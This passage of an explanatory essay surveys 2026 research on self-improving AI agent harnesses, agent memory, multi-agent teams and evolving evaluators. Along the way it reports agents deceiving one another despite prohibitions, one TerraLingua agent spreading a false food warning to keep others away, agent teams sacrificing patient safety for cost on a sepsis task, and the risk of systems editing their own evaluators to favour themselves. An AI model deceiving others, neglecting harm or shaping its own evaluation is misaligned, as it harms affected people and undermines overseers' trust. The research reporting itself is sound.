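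The genome may also have been an obstacle. Sharma later replaced it with a more flexible one and protected new variants from immediate competition. Genome complexity and the number of species then differed between the real and sham conditions in short preliminary runs of 5,000 generations with four random starting points.

A sham test for collectives could use the patch model instead. Cells would spend resources to build a wall around their patch, and in the sham runs the program would deduct those resources but leave the patch open. The experimenter would measure whether coordinated groups gained more from the wall than loners did. Before trusting a null result, the experimenter should add a ready-made wall that is known to favor groups and check that its effect appears in the results.

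## What do AI agent systems write for themselves, and does it shape their later work?

The agents in Sharma's simulation changed their surroundings but may have had no way to sense the change. AI agents built on language models can at least read what earlier agents left behind. They also depend on it, because the model's parameters usually stay the same from one run to the next, so an agent can pass something on to a later run only by leaving it outside the model.

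An agent system can leave code or text for itself. Code in the harness takes effect whenever the harness runs, but a saved note or role definition matters only if a later agent reads it and acts on it.

### An agent that rewrites its own harness

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started with a harness of only 49 lines. It held a few sentences of instructions, a tool for running commands, and a loop that called the model, ran the commands it asked for, and stopped when it asked for none. Xu wrote this seed. The agent then rewrote it over several rounds, each with the same steps:

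1. The agent attempts 60 tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They range from fixing software to serving bank customers.
2. A fresh session of the same model, running on the same harness, receives the code, the notes from earlier rounds, and complete records of the 60 attempts with their scores. It edits the code and updates the notes.
3. A program checks that the new version runs, changes only the harness, and adds no more lines than the round allows. The limit falls from 500 lines in the first round to 100 in the fifth.
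4. The new version runs the next 60 tasks and the next editing session.

If H is the harness (code and notes together), M the frozen model and E the records of the attempts, one round amounts to

H(t + 1) = edit(M, H(t), E(t))

This has the same form as Lewontin's equation for the environment, but his equation for the organism has no counterpart here because M never changes.

The third round with the model GPT-5.6 Sol shows how the notes and the code work together. In the second round, the agent had added a final check for the model to confirm that it had delivered what the task required. In its notes for the third round, the agent argued that a model rechecking its work in the same conversation tends to repeat its earlier reasoning. So, for tasks without a user to talk to, it changed the harness to clear the conversation, keep the task and the files, and have the model review the result.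 Later versions kept this review, and it ran on nearly every task without a user.

| Version | Lines of code | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 49 | |
| Round 1 | 279 | Shortening of long outputs, time limits, trimming of old messages |
| Round 2 | 343 | Check before finishing |
| Round 3 | 394 | Independent review |
| Round 4 | 414 | Detection of the end of a conversation |
| Round 5 | 430 | Rules for particular kinds of task |
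| Round 6 | 486 | Limits on viewing images |
| Round 7 | 524 | Deadlines for visual tasks |

The last two rounds used a new set of tasks, many involving images. But growth in code is weak evidence of its value. In an exploratory run without a limit on added lines, the harness reached 1,210 lines in five rounds and accumulated rules that applied only to individual tasks.

To measure the effect on later work, Xu ran four models on tasks the agents had not seen while editing. The table gives average scores out of 100.

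| Model | Seed | After five rounds | Harness built by engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8 | 59.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2 | 55.1 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5 | 37.2 | 54.8 |

Two of the models gained about 5 points and matched the harnesses that engineers built for regular use. The gain for GLM-5.3-Flash was small enough to be due to chance.

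For GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all of the gain came from runs that had previously crashed or run out of time. Its harness also raised the average on five other benchmarks from 58.5 to 70.9, mostly because of one search benchmark, where the score rose from 34 to 90. With the seed harness, a broad search could return more text than the model could take in, which ended the run. The new code shortened the output, and it helped most where this problem was common. On the other four benchmarks, the average rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance.

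### When an agent's edits make things worse

GPT-5.6 Luna ended up 9 points below the seed. In the first round, it added code that deleted old messages when a conversation grew long. This removed information the model still needed, so the model repeated work and its runs became longer. The agent took the long runs as a sign of useless repetition and cut the history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds. In tasks that involved a user, the code could also delete the user's request. By the fifth round, 31% of runs timed out, up from 6% at the start.

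This is a small version of what Greif and Laitin call a self-undermining institution. Each version of the harness produced the evidence that led the agent to make the next one worse, and the process didn't stop this because its only requirement was that a new version run. Even the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made a mistake of this kind. In the seventh round, it added a rule that made one category of older tasks impossible to complete, and its score on that benchmark fell from 47 to 38. Xu had included 20 old tasks in that round to guard against such losses, but none were from that category.

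Code that an agent writes can clearly improve or worsen its later work. It is less clear whether better code also makes the agent a better editor. Xu didn't test the parts of the method separately, so we can't tell how much the notes contributed or whether an agent working on the seed throughout would have made equally good edits. One case suggests that better code may help with editing. GLM-5.3-Flash ran out of time in its fifth editing session because a test script never finished. A repair session added a time limit on commands, and the next attempt at editing succeeded.

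Little of this code is orchestration code in the strict sense, because there is only one agent to direct. The editing prompt mentioned subagents (helpers the main agent can call), memory and reusable skills as possible additions, but none of the four models added any of them. Independent review comes closest to orchestration, because the same model reviews the work without seeing its earlier conversation.

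### Testing an edit before keeping it

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, survey a wider range of systems and describe a general cycle. The system diagnoses recurring failures, proposes an edit, tests it, and keeps it if it passes. Some systems save several versions, and others merge the edit into the version they use. In several systems, the edits have included a separate agent that reviews changes before the main agent finishes, so self-editing sometimes does produce orchestration code.

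Diagnosing a failure requires separating flaws in the harness from limits of the model. If the model works out the right fix but a tool rejects its format, the harness is at fault. If every tool works and the model still gets the answer wrong on each attempt, editing the harness probably won't help.

Shah and Kathrotia tried the cycle on software bugs with a seed of 142 lines in four modules. One model did the tasks and a stronger one edited the harness, so an AI system wrote the new code, but not the agent that had to work with it. People wrote the seed and set the conditions for accepting an edit. They compared several ways of editing on 40 tasks that the editor hadn't seen:

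| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens used per task |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2 | 114,800 |
| Written rules only | 1 | 60,500 |
| Rewriting the whole harness without tests | 17 | 451,600 |
| Editing one module at a time, with tests | 16 | 46,700 |

(A token is a short piece of text, roughly a word or part of one.)

The tested version solved about as many tasks as the full rewrite while processing about a tenth as much text. One proposed edit raised the agents' turn limit from 12 to 18. It improved results on the development tasks but worsened them on a separate set and used too many tokens, so the system rejected it. This kind of check might also have caught Luna's deletions.

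The written rules did worst. The first told the agent not to finish without a tested change, but on one of the two software projects, the number of runs that ended without one rose from three (15%) to six (30%). With so few runs, the increase could be chance, but the rule didn't stop the behavior. Code that blocked the agent from finishing was much more effective.

The edited harness also helped a stronger model that had no part in developing it. That model solved 4 of the 40 tasks with the seed harness and 15 with the tested version.

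The survey and the self-editing experiment differ on which models benefit most. Shah and Kathrotia report that mid-sized models propose edits about as good as those of the strongest models, and that moderately capable models gain most from using them. Xu found that the stronger model in each family gained more. The results likely differ because Xu's agents had to write the edits as well as use them, with no test to remove the bad ones.

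### What happens when an agent loses its notes?

A memory store is easier to test than code, because an experimenter can erase part of it without changing anything else. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes 13 agents that spent 30 hours in a simulated world and wrote down what they learned. The world started with 12 blocks, enough for two towers. Almost all of the agents discovered they could make more blocks by throwing a rock hard enough to shatter it.

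The researchers erased every mention of this technique from one agent's memory files and compared that agent with an intact copy over five one-hour runs on each of four goals. The average number of towers fell from six to two, the number the original blocks allowed, while scores on the other three goals didn't change. The agent had written the files itself, and they lasted into later runs. Losing only the ability that depended on the erased knowledge is better evidence that the files shaped its later work than a general decline would be, since erasing files might harm an agent in other ways.

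*Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) reports a test of whether an agent's notes affect its later work on the same task. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the harness starts a new one, and the agent has to rely on files it saved earlier. The researchers copied runs at this point and continued them with the notes intact, blank, or replaced by notes of similar length from a different task in the same environment. Blank notes lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points and the wrong notes lowered it by 11.5, so the content of the notes mattered. People had trained these agents to use saved files, but the agents wrote the contents. The test didn't cover later tasks, so it doesn't show that notes carry over to them.

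*Can LLM Agents Learn to Test?* (2026) reports an experiment close to the sham building described earlier. The system tests phone apps, and one of its agents reflects on past runs and writes summaries. The researchers let this agent keep writing but hid some or all of this memory from the other agents, so the system still produced the memory but couldn't use the hidden parts. The full system passed all 12 runs. It passed six when the researchers hid only the records of particular events, and none when they hid only the general facts, only the instructions for carrying out procedures, or all the memory.

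The effect looks very large, but the 12 runs repeated just four tasks. The researchers report a p-value of 0.0005 for the drop from 12 passes to none, and warn that it doesn't establish the result for other tasks or apps. If we count each task once, the same kind of test can't give a p-value below 0.125, even if all four tasks change in the same direction.

Erasing or hiding a store shows whether an agent uses it, but not whether the agent's own summarizing added anything, since a plain log of earlier runs might have worked just as well. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends comparing versions of an agent with no memory, with the raw records, and with the memory the agent distilled from them. It also recommends limiting the comparison to tasks for which the store could have held something relevant. Otherwise an agent with memory may appear better only because it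 faced easier tasks.

### Who decides what each agent does?

People usually write the roles in a team of agents, but they can leave some of this work to a manager agent. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) set up a team of one manager and eight coders to build a program. The manager then divided the task into eight parts and wrote detailed assignments for each coder.

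One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The team had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the team had to choose between safety and cost. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a perfect program that treated 27 of them would cost $1,445 per patient. A program that met the cost target could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the cases.

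*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had found that teams tend to favor the business goal. Srinivasan and colleagues found the same on the sepsis task. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two.

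Part of the explanation is that nobody in the team took responsibility for the program as a whole. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the combined program was safe, and when they noticed harm, they more often ignored it or treated it as someone else's concern. This isn't quite free-riding, because the coders did the work they had been given. But checking the whole program was nobody's job, even though it benefited everyone, much like repairing a thatch that many birds share.

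Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues then told the manager to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. In other runs, they told the manager to write a safety specification for all the coders. Both measures could make teams safer, but the results on the sepsis task were uneven. Naming a safety lead worked well with three of the five models, while the specification alone helped modestly and inconsistently. Only the two together reliably made teams as safe as single agents. The comparison included single agents with extra safety instructions, which makes it less likely that the teams improved only because they were reminded about safety.

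So a role definition can change what a team does. But people came up with this role and the document, and the manager chose the coder and wrote the text. Each team also worked on its own run, so the experiment can't show whether later teams would keep a safety lead if nobody told them to.

### Notes that outlive their writers

The agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) had much more freedom. Twenty of them started on a grid with scarce food. They lived for at most 100 timesteps, could produce offspring if they had enough energy, and could leave text on any square they occupied. Another agent that came to the square could read, revise, take or destroy the text. All the agents ran on the same frozen model, so what the population learned could build up across lifetimes only through these texts or through messages. *TerraLingua* compares this to niche construction and describes the texts as a form of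 stigmergy.

People wrote the physical rules and gave each agent a set of personality traits, which its offspring inherited with small changes, and the agents wrote the rest. Most of their texts were routine messages such as greetings and lists of food locations, but some were more ambitious, including one that divided the map into zones to reduce crowding and a wiki with instructions for contributors. Late in one run, agents wrote some texts ordering every agent to report to a command post and others urging agents to ignore such orders.

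Some agents wrote role definitions. One guide recommended that agents high in openness explore unknown areas, neurotic agents look after safety, and conscientious agents plan routes. It drew on earlier guides for particular traits and named agents as examples. Nobody had told the agents to divide the work this way.

Later agents read what others left. On average, 40.6% of the agents in a text's own community read it, compared with 6.0% of agents outside. This difference partly reflects how the researchers identified communities. They grouped agents that had often met, talked or exchanged texts, and such agents would be more likely to come across the same texts anyway. The figures also don't measure whether agents followed what they read, and not every text was reliable. One agent falsely warned that food was scarce in the south, and its recorded reasoning shows that it hoped to keep the others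 away.

The researchers also had a language model trace which earlier texts each new one drew on. The longest chains of text-to-text links averaged 175 steps in the standard runs, compared with 102 when food was plentiful and agents had a longer record of recent events. These links depend on the model's judgment, but long chains would be hard to explain if agents never used older texts.

In the most informative comparison, agents could still write texts but couldn't see any existing ones, so this too resembles a sham test. Division of labor and collective memory fell to their lowest levels in any of the eight conditions, and the agents split into more numerous, looser communities. The drop in collective memory was almost guaranteed, since a group can hardly keep shared records that nobody can see. The drop in division of labor is more informative, although a language model made these ratings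 as well.

Yet the populations lasted longer without visible texts, averaging 2,251 timesteps compared with 1,671 in the standard runs. The researchers suggest this was because agents had less to think about. With only five runs per condition, the difference may not be reliable, but it doesn't support the idea that the texts helped populations survive. The texts seem to have made agents more organized without making them better off. As with the acorn ants in their divided nest, greater organization isn't evidence that selection favored it.

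Writing can also take too much of an agent's time. When people encouraged the agents to be creative, each agent wrote 9.6 texts on average, versus 5.3 in the standard runs. But the agents neglected gathering food and reproducing, and the populations died out after about 108 timesteps. Writing used no energy, but an agent could take only one action per timestep, so each text took the place of another action.

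### Agents that make laws

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a formal way to change their rules. It ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. In four towns, every agent used the same model, and the fifth had a mixture. People wrote the first constitution, required 70% of the vote for a proposal to pass, and gave each agent a role, such as engineer or conflict mediator. (According to the paper, agents in an earlier simulation, Project Sid, took up specialized roles by themselves.) Under these rules, agents could add articles to the constitution, create shared tools, and admit or remove members.

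| Town | Agents alive at the end | Articles added | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | None |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | Extreme |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | Medium |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | Extreme |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | Low |

It is unclear whether the new laws helped towns survive. The two towns that added no articles died out, but the mixed town passed more articles than the Gemini town and lost seven agents, while the Gemini town lost none despite constant crime. The towns also ran on different models, which could explain the differences in both lawmaking and survival. Akkil and colleagues counted the new articles but didn't measure whether agents obeyed them. The table shows one representative run for each town, though the general pattern was similar in repeated runs.

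People wrote the agents' starting instructions, which prohibited deception, yet the records of the peaceful Claude town contain 18 confirmed cases of it, mostly agents begging for credits while hiding the ones they had. The code, however, blocked agents from voting anywhere but the town hall. That restriction didn't depend on the agents' willingness to follow it, unlike the instruction against deception or the written rule about finishing that the software agents ignored.

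The new tools were code too, but the agents hardly used them. Agents across all five towns added only two tools. They ran one six times and the other three times, and neither had more than two users. The agents sometimes made more use of each other's writing. On the twelfth day, a Claude agent in the mixed town published an analysis of aggression that cited four earlier papers from the town, including one by the other Claude agent.

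None of the towns shows whether newcomers would adopt rules they had no part in making, because no new agents ever arrived. The mixed town came closest to adding one when its agents passed a proposal to create a new member called Lux. They spent several days preparing a welcome, including a protocol and a letter. Lux never appeared, although the town's records marked the proposal as implemented.

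## Would what AI agents write keep favoring work in groups?

In *TerraLingua*, the texts that agents left for each other made them more organized, but populations that couldn't see any texts lasted longer. An evaluator that judged populations by how long they lasted might well have discarded the organized ones. Any group of agents could likewise be discarded if a single agent scores higher, however useful the group's notes and role definitions are.

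### Agents as niche constructors

*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski, March 2026) calls AI agent systems "niche constructors." One example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can delegate parts of a task to helper agents. It changes the code it works on, and some of those changes make its own later work easier. Another example is a project in which AI agents made 110 improvements in 12 hours to a program for training language models. Baciak and colleagues argue that in both cases, agents change the environment in which people will judge later systems.

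They also expect teams to have an advantage. They start with F, the fitness of a single system, which combines its capability, trustworthiness, affordability and compliance with local rules. For a team of K agents they multiply it:

F(team) = F × (1 + ηρ/√K)

Here ρ is the share of pairs of agents that exchange useful information, and η measures how efficiently the team coordinates. If four agents all exchange useful information and η is 0.5, the team's fitness is 25% higher. But η is always positive and ρ can't be negative, so the formula assumes that working as a team is never a disadvantage. Baciak and colleagues leave full testing against data to future work.

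Their examples support the first two links of the feedback loop, that agents change their surroundings and that the changes can last. They are weaker evidence that the changes favor work in groups, because a well-organized codebase may help any later agent, even one working alone, much as improved soil helps any earthworm.

A stronger argument that agents' writing would keep favoring group work is that some of it is useful only to groups. For example, a single agent has little use for orchestration code that divides work among eight coders. If agents keep improving such code, teamwork becomes more efficient and reliable. Teams' advantage over single agents could then grow, and teams could continue improving the code.

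What agents write might stop favoring work in groups, because most evaluators measure only the result. A team's orchestration code is kept if the team scores higher, and a better single agent can make all of that code obsolete at once.

### When does a team outscore a single agent?

Many comparisons give teams different prompts, tools or budgets from single agents, so they can't isolate the effect of teamwork. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, kept the prompts and tools the same and set the same limit on total steps, which a team had to divide among its members. In a revised version from 2026, they report 260 combinations of models, tasks and five arrangements:

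- A single agent works alone.
- In a loose group, agents work separately, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- In a centralized team, a coordinator assigns work and checks it.
- In a decentralized team, agents discuss the task until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also message each other.

This design compares organized groups with loose groups and loners. The table shows average success rates on four kinds of task. Some figures for loose groups are approximate.

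| Task | Single agent | Loose group | Best organized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% |
| Office work | 63% | 56% | 66% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 35% |

Organized teams beat loose groups on all four tasks, but they beat single agents by a wide margin only on financial analysis. On planning, every kind of group did much worse than a single agent.

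The run records suggest why. Financial questions have parts that several agents can research at once, such as news and company filings. A single agent worked through them one by one and didn't search widely enough. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. The messages used up steps without making the task easier.

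Kim and colleagues also tested two kinds of programming task, with only 20 tasks per combination. On software repair tasks, every kind of group did slightly worse than a single agent. On command-line tasks, loose groups did 2% better than a single agent and centralized teams did 19% worse.

Teams did more work than a single agent even though both had the same limits. By Kim's measure, loose groups had 58% more overhead than a single agent, centralized teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. The teams' gain on the financial task may therefore come partly from extra work as well as from organization. The difference in work less easily explains the teams' losses, because they did worse than a single agent despite doing more.

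Across all the tasks, adding agents tended to lower scores once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time. But one kind of team did slightly better on office work, where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. Kim's statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

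The strongest models in the main experiments, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the best models of December 2026. If the 45% pattern still holds, teams will help with fewer of today's tasks as models improve. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Gao and others in which the benefits of teams shrank as models improved. But people also give better models harder tasks, so teams may always help with some tasks.

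A newer paper, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026), tests agents that work with a user. The researchers published their plan in advance and released all their records. They point out that existing rules for when to add agents come from tasks without users, and conclude that "the burden of proof lies with the multi-agent design." They also cite a study in which single agents outperformed teams on questions requiring several steps of reasoning when both had the same token budget for thinking.

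### Does automated design search find teams?

If evaluators favored teams, programs that search for better agent designs should often produce them. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) describes a search with a very different result. One agent repeatedly rewrote the harness of another, whose task was to match descriptions of Chinese criminal cases to 191 possible charges. The harness came to rely on a conventional text classifier, a statistical program that sorts cases by the short sequences of characters they contain. Accuracy rose from 13.5% to 50%. Nothing in the search favored teams, or even having a language model judge each case.

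Hebbar and colleagues report that in earlier systems, too, most edits to the harness improved routine functions such as reading the model's output and retrying failed steps. Xu's agents added no helpers, but some of the systems Shah and Kathrotia surveyed added a separate reviewer. These cases show no sign of a general move toward teams, but none of the experiments was designed to measure one.

A search could also miss a good team because of where it starts. On web research, single agents succeeded 32% of the time, loose groups 21% and the best organized teams 35%. If a search started with a single agent, then added more agents and only later organized them, its results would get worse before they got better, as in the fitness valley in the model by Doulcier and colleagues. An AI agent can cross this valley more easily than a cell can, because it can write a complete team in one edit. But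 it might get the first version of the orchestration code wrong and abandon the idea.

Even when a search improves a design, the cause can be hard to identify. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) cites research in which automatically edited harnesses failed to beat simple ways of using more computation on each task. If a search produces a team of agents, researchers should therefore compare it with a single agent given the same extra computation.

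### Who benefits from a memory store?

Suppose a team of agents scores 70 with a memory store it has built up over many runs and 55 without the store, while a new single agent with no store scores 62. The store seems to favor the team, since the team outscores the single agent only when it has the store.

But nobody has tried giving the store to the single agent. Suppose it then scores 74:

| | Without the store | With the store |
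|---|---|---|
| Team | 55 | 70 |
| Single agent | 62 | 74 |

The single agent now wins with or without the store. The store adds 15 points to the team's score and 12 to the single agent's, and that difference is too small to change which one the evaluator keeps. In practice, the store favors whoever inherits it rather than the group in particular. If the single agent had scored only 64 with the store, the team would have gone from 7 points behind without it to 6 points ahead with it, and the store would have favored the group.

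An experiment in *Hyperagents* by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) shows how well a self-written structure can serve an agent that didn't help build it. A hyperagent is a program made up of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites the whole program, including its own code. In earlier runs on reviewing research papers and training simulated robots, meta agents wrote code to track their results and built a memory of lessons. In one note, a meta agent wrote that an early version was the most accurate but rejected too many papers, and recommended combining its critical reasoning with the better balance of a later version.

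Zhang and colleagues then moved these hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to difficult math problems. They kept the meta agent fixed and let it produce new task agents for 50 rounds:

| Carried over from earlier runs | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The evolved meta agent helped a new task agent almost as much as it helped the one it had evolved with. Zhang and colleagues credit the memory and tracking code for much of this, but they transferred the whole meta agent, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the memory. Part of the gain also came from correcting the answer format, because the starting agent had scored zero for not following it.

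Anyone with access to a team's memory store can easily copy it, whereas a termite mound stays where the termites built it. A team of agents therefore can't count on keeping the benefit of what it writes to itself. General facts about a codebase would help almost any agent, but a record of which member understands which part of the code would mainly help that team, just as narrow corridors mainly help termites that have soldiers.

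### Agents that evolve in groups

In *Group-Evolving Agents*, Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) set out to make a group of agents the unit of evolution. They built on *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a method in which agents edit their own code and a program tests the results. (A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. The Darwin version relies on test results instead of proofs.) In Weng's version of this earlier method, each agent learns only from its own lineage. The new method pools experience:

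1. A program ranks all the agents produced so far and selects two as parents.
2. It collects each parent's earlier code changes, along with the full record of a task that the parent failed.
3. Both parents read the pooled material, and each uses it to edit its own code.
4. The program tests the two new agents and adds them to the archive if they work.

The ranking multiplies an agent's test score by the square root of its novelty. Novelty measures how much the tasks an agent solves differ from those solved by the four agents most similar to it. For example, an agent with a score of 0.6 and a novelty of 0.25 gets 0.30, while one with a score of 0.5 and a novelty of 0.49 gets 0.35 and ranks higher despite solving fewer tasks.

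Weng and colleagues compared the methods using the same number of new agents, 60 for one coding benchmark and 40 for another. Each method cost roughly $13,000 on the first benchmark and $1,500 on the second. The best agent that evolved with pooled experience solved 71.0% of the tasks in the first benchmark, compared with 56.7% for the best agent that evolved alone. On the second, the figures were 88.3% and 68.3%.

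Pooling helped useful tools spread. Of nine important tools, the best agent from the pooled method had eight and the best from the isolated method had five. Other agents in the isolated method had invented the four missing tools, but those tools never reached the best agent's lineage. Pooling also helped with repairs. When the researchers deliberately broke an agent's code, an agent paired with a working partner fixed the fault in 1.4 rounds on average, while an agent on its own took 5.

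The researchers impose the grouping. Their program chooses both members, fixes the group size at two and makes the members share their records. No agent can leave, recruit a third member or refuse to share.

Despite what the name suggests, the group also doesn't carry forward as a unit. The program ranks agents individually and adds each new one to the archive separately, so the next pair could include agents from different groups. This resembles the model by Powers and colleagues in which groups dissolve into a common pool, but individuals in that model inherit a preferred group size. Here nothing an agent writes can change the size of its group, so selection can't favor larger groups or working alone.

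The method also ends by producing a single agent. The agents learn from each other between tests, but the benchmarks score each one separately, so better teamwork on a task would not raise their scores. The arrangement helps agents learn together, but its benefits go to those that can work alone.

Pooling experience doesn't require a group either. In *Hyperagents*, a meta agent can read the whole archive of earlier agents and their results. A useful control for Weng's experiment would give one agent the pooled records of two and let it evolve alone. If it did as well as the pair, the advantage would come from access to more experience, not from the pairing.

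### Who decides which agents survive?

The answer depends on who or what evaluates the agents' work. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, sort the feedback that guides self-improving systems into four kinds by source: people, the environment (for instance, whether a program runs), AI judges, and sources that themselves change with experience. Groups might fare differently depending on the source. A person might prefer a team with clear responsibilities because its work is easier to check, while a software test measures only whether the code works.

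*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) classifies 1,250 papers, partly by who confirms that a change is an improvement. In nearly all of them, an automatic signal guides the changes and people audit the outcome. Systems that rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review are rare.

Even with a fixed evaluator, whether a team survives can depend on the scoring formula. On financial analysis, Kim and colleagues' centralized teams had an average success score of 0.63, compared with 0.35 for single agents, so an evaluator that counted only success would keep the team. Kim and colleagues also define an efficiency score, which divides success by the number of turns relative to a single agent. They report an overhead of 285% for centralized teams in general, which means 3.85 times as many turns. If that figure holds for financial analysis, the team's efficiency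 score would be about 0.16 and the single agent's would be 0.35. The same team could therefore survive in one company and disappear in another that includes the number of turns in its scoring.

Hyperagents can change much about themselves, including how they look for improvements. But in the main experiments they couldn't change how the program scored them or chose parents. It favored as parents agents with high scores and few working offspring. A hyperagent can edit any of its code, so it could in principle rewrite itself as a team. Later versions would probably inherit that arrangement if it scored well, but the evaluator gave no credit for teamwork itself.

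The program also kept low-scoring agents in its archive, so a search could return to an unpromising design and improve it. With the archive, the typical run reached 0.71 on reviewing papers and 0.37 on training robots, compared with 0 and 0.12 when each new agent replaced its parent. An archive might also help a search get from a single agent to a well-organized team through the lower-scoring designs in between, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this.

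### When the evaluator evolves too

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator evolve along with the agents it judges. Each entry in their archive is a workspace with several roles. For programming, these are a coder, a reviewer that judges code, and a meta agent that can edit all of them.

The search runs in periods called epochs. During each epoch, the same reviewer judges every coder while the search develops new reviewers. At the end, the program tests the reviewers on cases with known answers, such as code changes that people accepted or rejected. A new reviewer takes over only if it does better than the old one. The program then erases the scores that depended on the old reviewer, so it doesn't mix two standards.

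To avoid promoting a reviewer that was merely lucky, the program uses a cautious estimate of its success rate. For S successes and F failures, this estimate is a low percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F)

The 5th percentile of the estimated success rate is about 0.53 for a reviewer with 8 successes in 10 cases and about 0.73 for one with 80 in 100. Both reviewers succeeded in 80% of their cases, but the second figure is higher because it is based on more evidence.

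The program could still replace a reviewer with a worse one. Suppose every reviewer's estimated score is within a margin of error η of its true score. If the new reviewer has the higher estimate, its true score can be at most 2η below the old one's, because the program may have overrated the new reviewer by η and underrated the old one by η. With a margin of 0.02, the new reviewer could be worse by up to 0.04. Small losses could in principle add up over many replacements, but the program uses the same set of known cases each time, which limits how far the standard can drift.

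The best coder from this search solved 82.1% of new tasks on a programming benchmark called DeepSWE, compared with 75.0% for the best coder from a search with a fixed evaluator. In research paper writing, which has no objective test, a panel of AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from this search and 21.8% of those from the fixed-evaluator search, at similar search costs.

The experiments' results also depend heavily on the reviewer. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues corrected this by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time.

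A comparison of programs that write mathematical proofs is less reassuring. Proofs from the new method averaged 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for those from a program designed by people. But one of the three graders had evolved in the same search as the winning program, and without that grader the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. All these differences are small compared with the uncertainty, but the new method's apparent lead depended on that grader. More generally, a system that could edit its own evaluator could come to favor itself.

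The Red Queen Gödel Machine comes closer to selecting groups than *Group-Evolving Agents* does. It scores a workspace by averaging over its roles. In an invented example, a workspace whose coder succeeds 80% of the time and whose reviewer succeeds 40% of the time averages 60%, so it loses to one where both succeed 65% of the time. The coder and reviewer are therefore selected together. In the DeepSWE run, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that both roles used.

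The search also chooses parents by the pooled results of a workspace and all its descendants, so it can favor a tool or memory that helps later generations more than it helps its builder. An old termite mound may benefit unrelated newcomers, but the search program tracks descent and credits the ancestor for its descendants' results.

But the researchers chose the roles and the scoring rule that keeps them together. At the end of a search, they can also pick the workspace with the best coder, even if its reviewer is poor. To test whether the pair had become self-sustaining, they could start scoring only the coder's work and let later versions delete the reviewer. If the reviewer was still there after many rounds of editing, it would probably be helping the coder enough to justify the resources it uses. Testing reviewers against known cases can't show this, because it measures how well they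 judge, not the value of working in a pair.

### When agents' writing becomes training data

Xu's agents changed only the harness, but over a longer period the model changes too. Developers train new models on large collections of text and code, and a growing part of this comes from older models. With M for the model and D for the data, Lewontin's two equations become:

M(t + 1) = train(D(t))

D(t + 1) = D(t) + new human writing + new writing by systems that use M(t)

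Models' writing enters later training data and their code becomes infrastructure, so models partly create the world that later models learn to predict. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) describes this as niche construction.

Dalla Riva also proves that a model can treat two situations as the same without predicting less well only if any given text is equally likely to come next in both. If agents in training transcripts respond differently to a manager's order and a colleague's suggestion, a model that confuses the two will predict the transcripts less well, so training favors learning the difference. The theorem concerns an ideal predictor, and Dalla Riva's experiments used small models trained on translations of three books, so neither shows how large models learn from records of teamwork.

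Even if models learn from such records, this could either encourage or discourage work in groups. A model trained on many transcripts of successful teams might become better at delegating and following a role. It might also learn to do what every member did, so that one agent could replace the team. Because other developers can train on whatever agents publish, models that had no part in the teamwork could benefit as much as the models that did it.

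An agent can also change a model more directly, by updating its parameters. In the experiment on criminal cases, the agent in charge did this to the model that performed the task after changes to the harness stopped helping. Accuracy rose from 50% to 70.1%. The updated model was better at writing classification programs, a skill that again gave no particular advantage to a team.

### What developers still control

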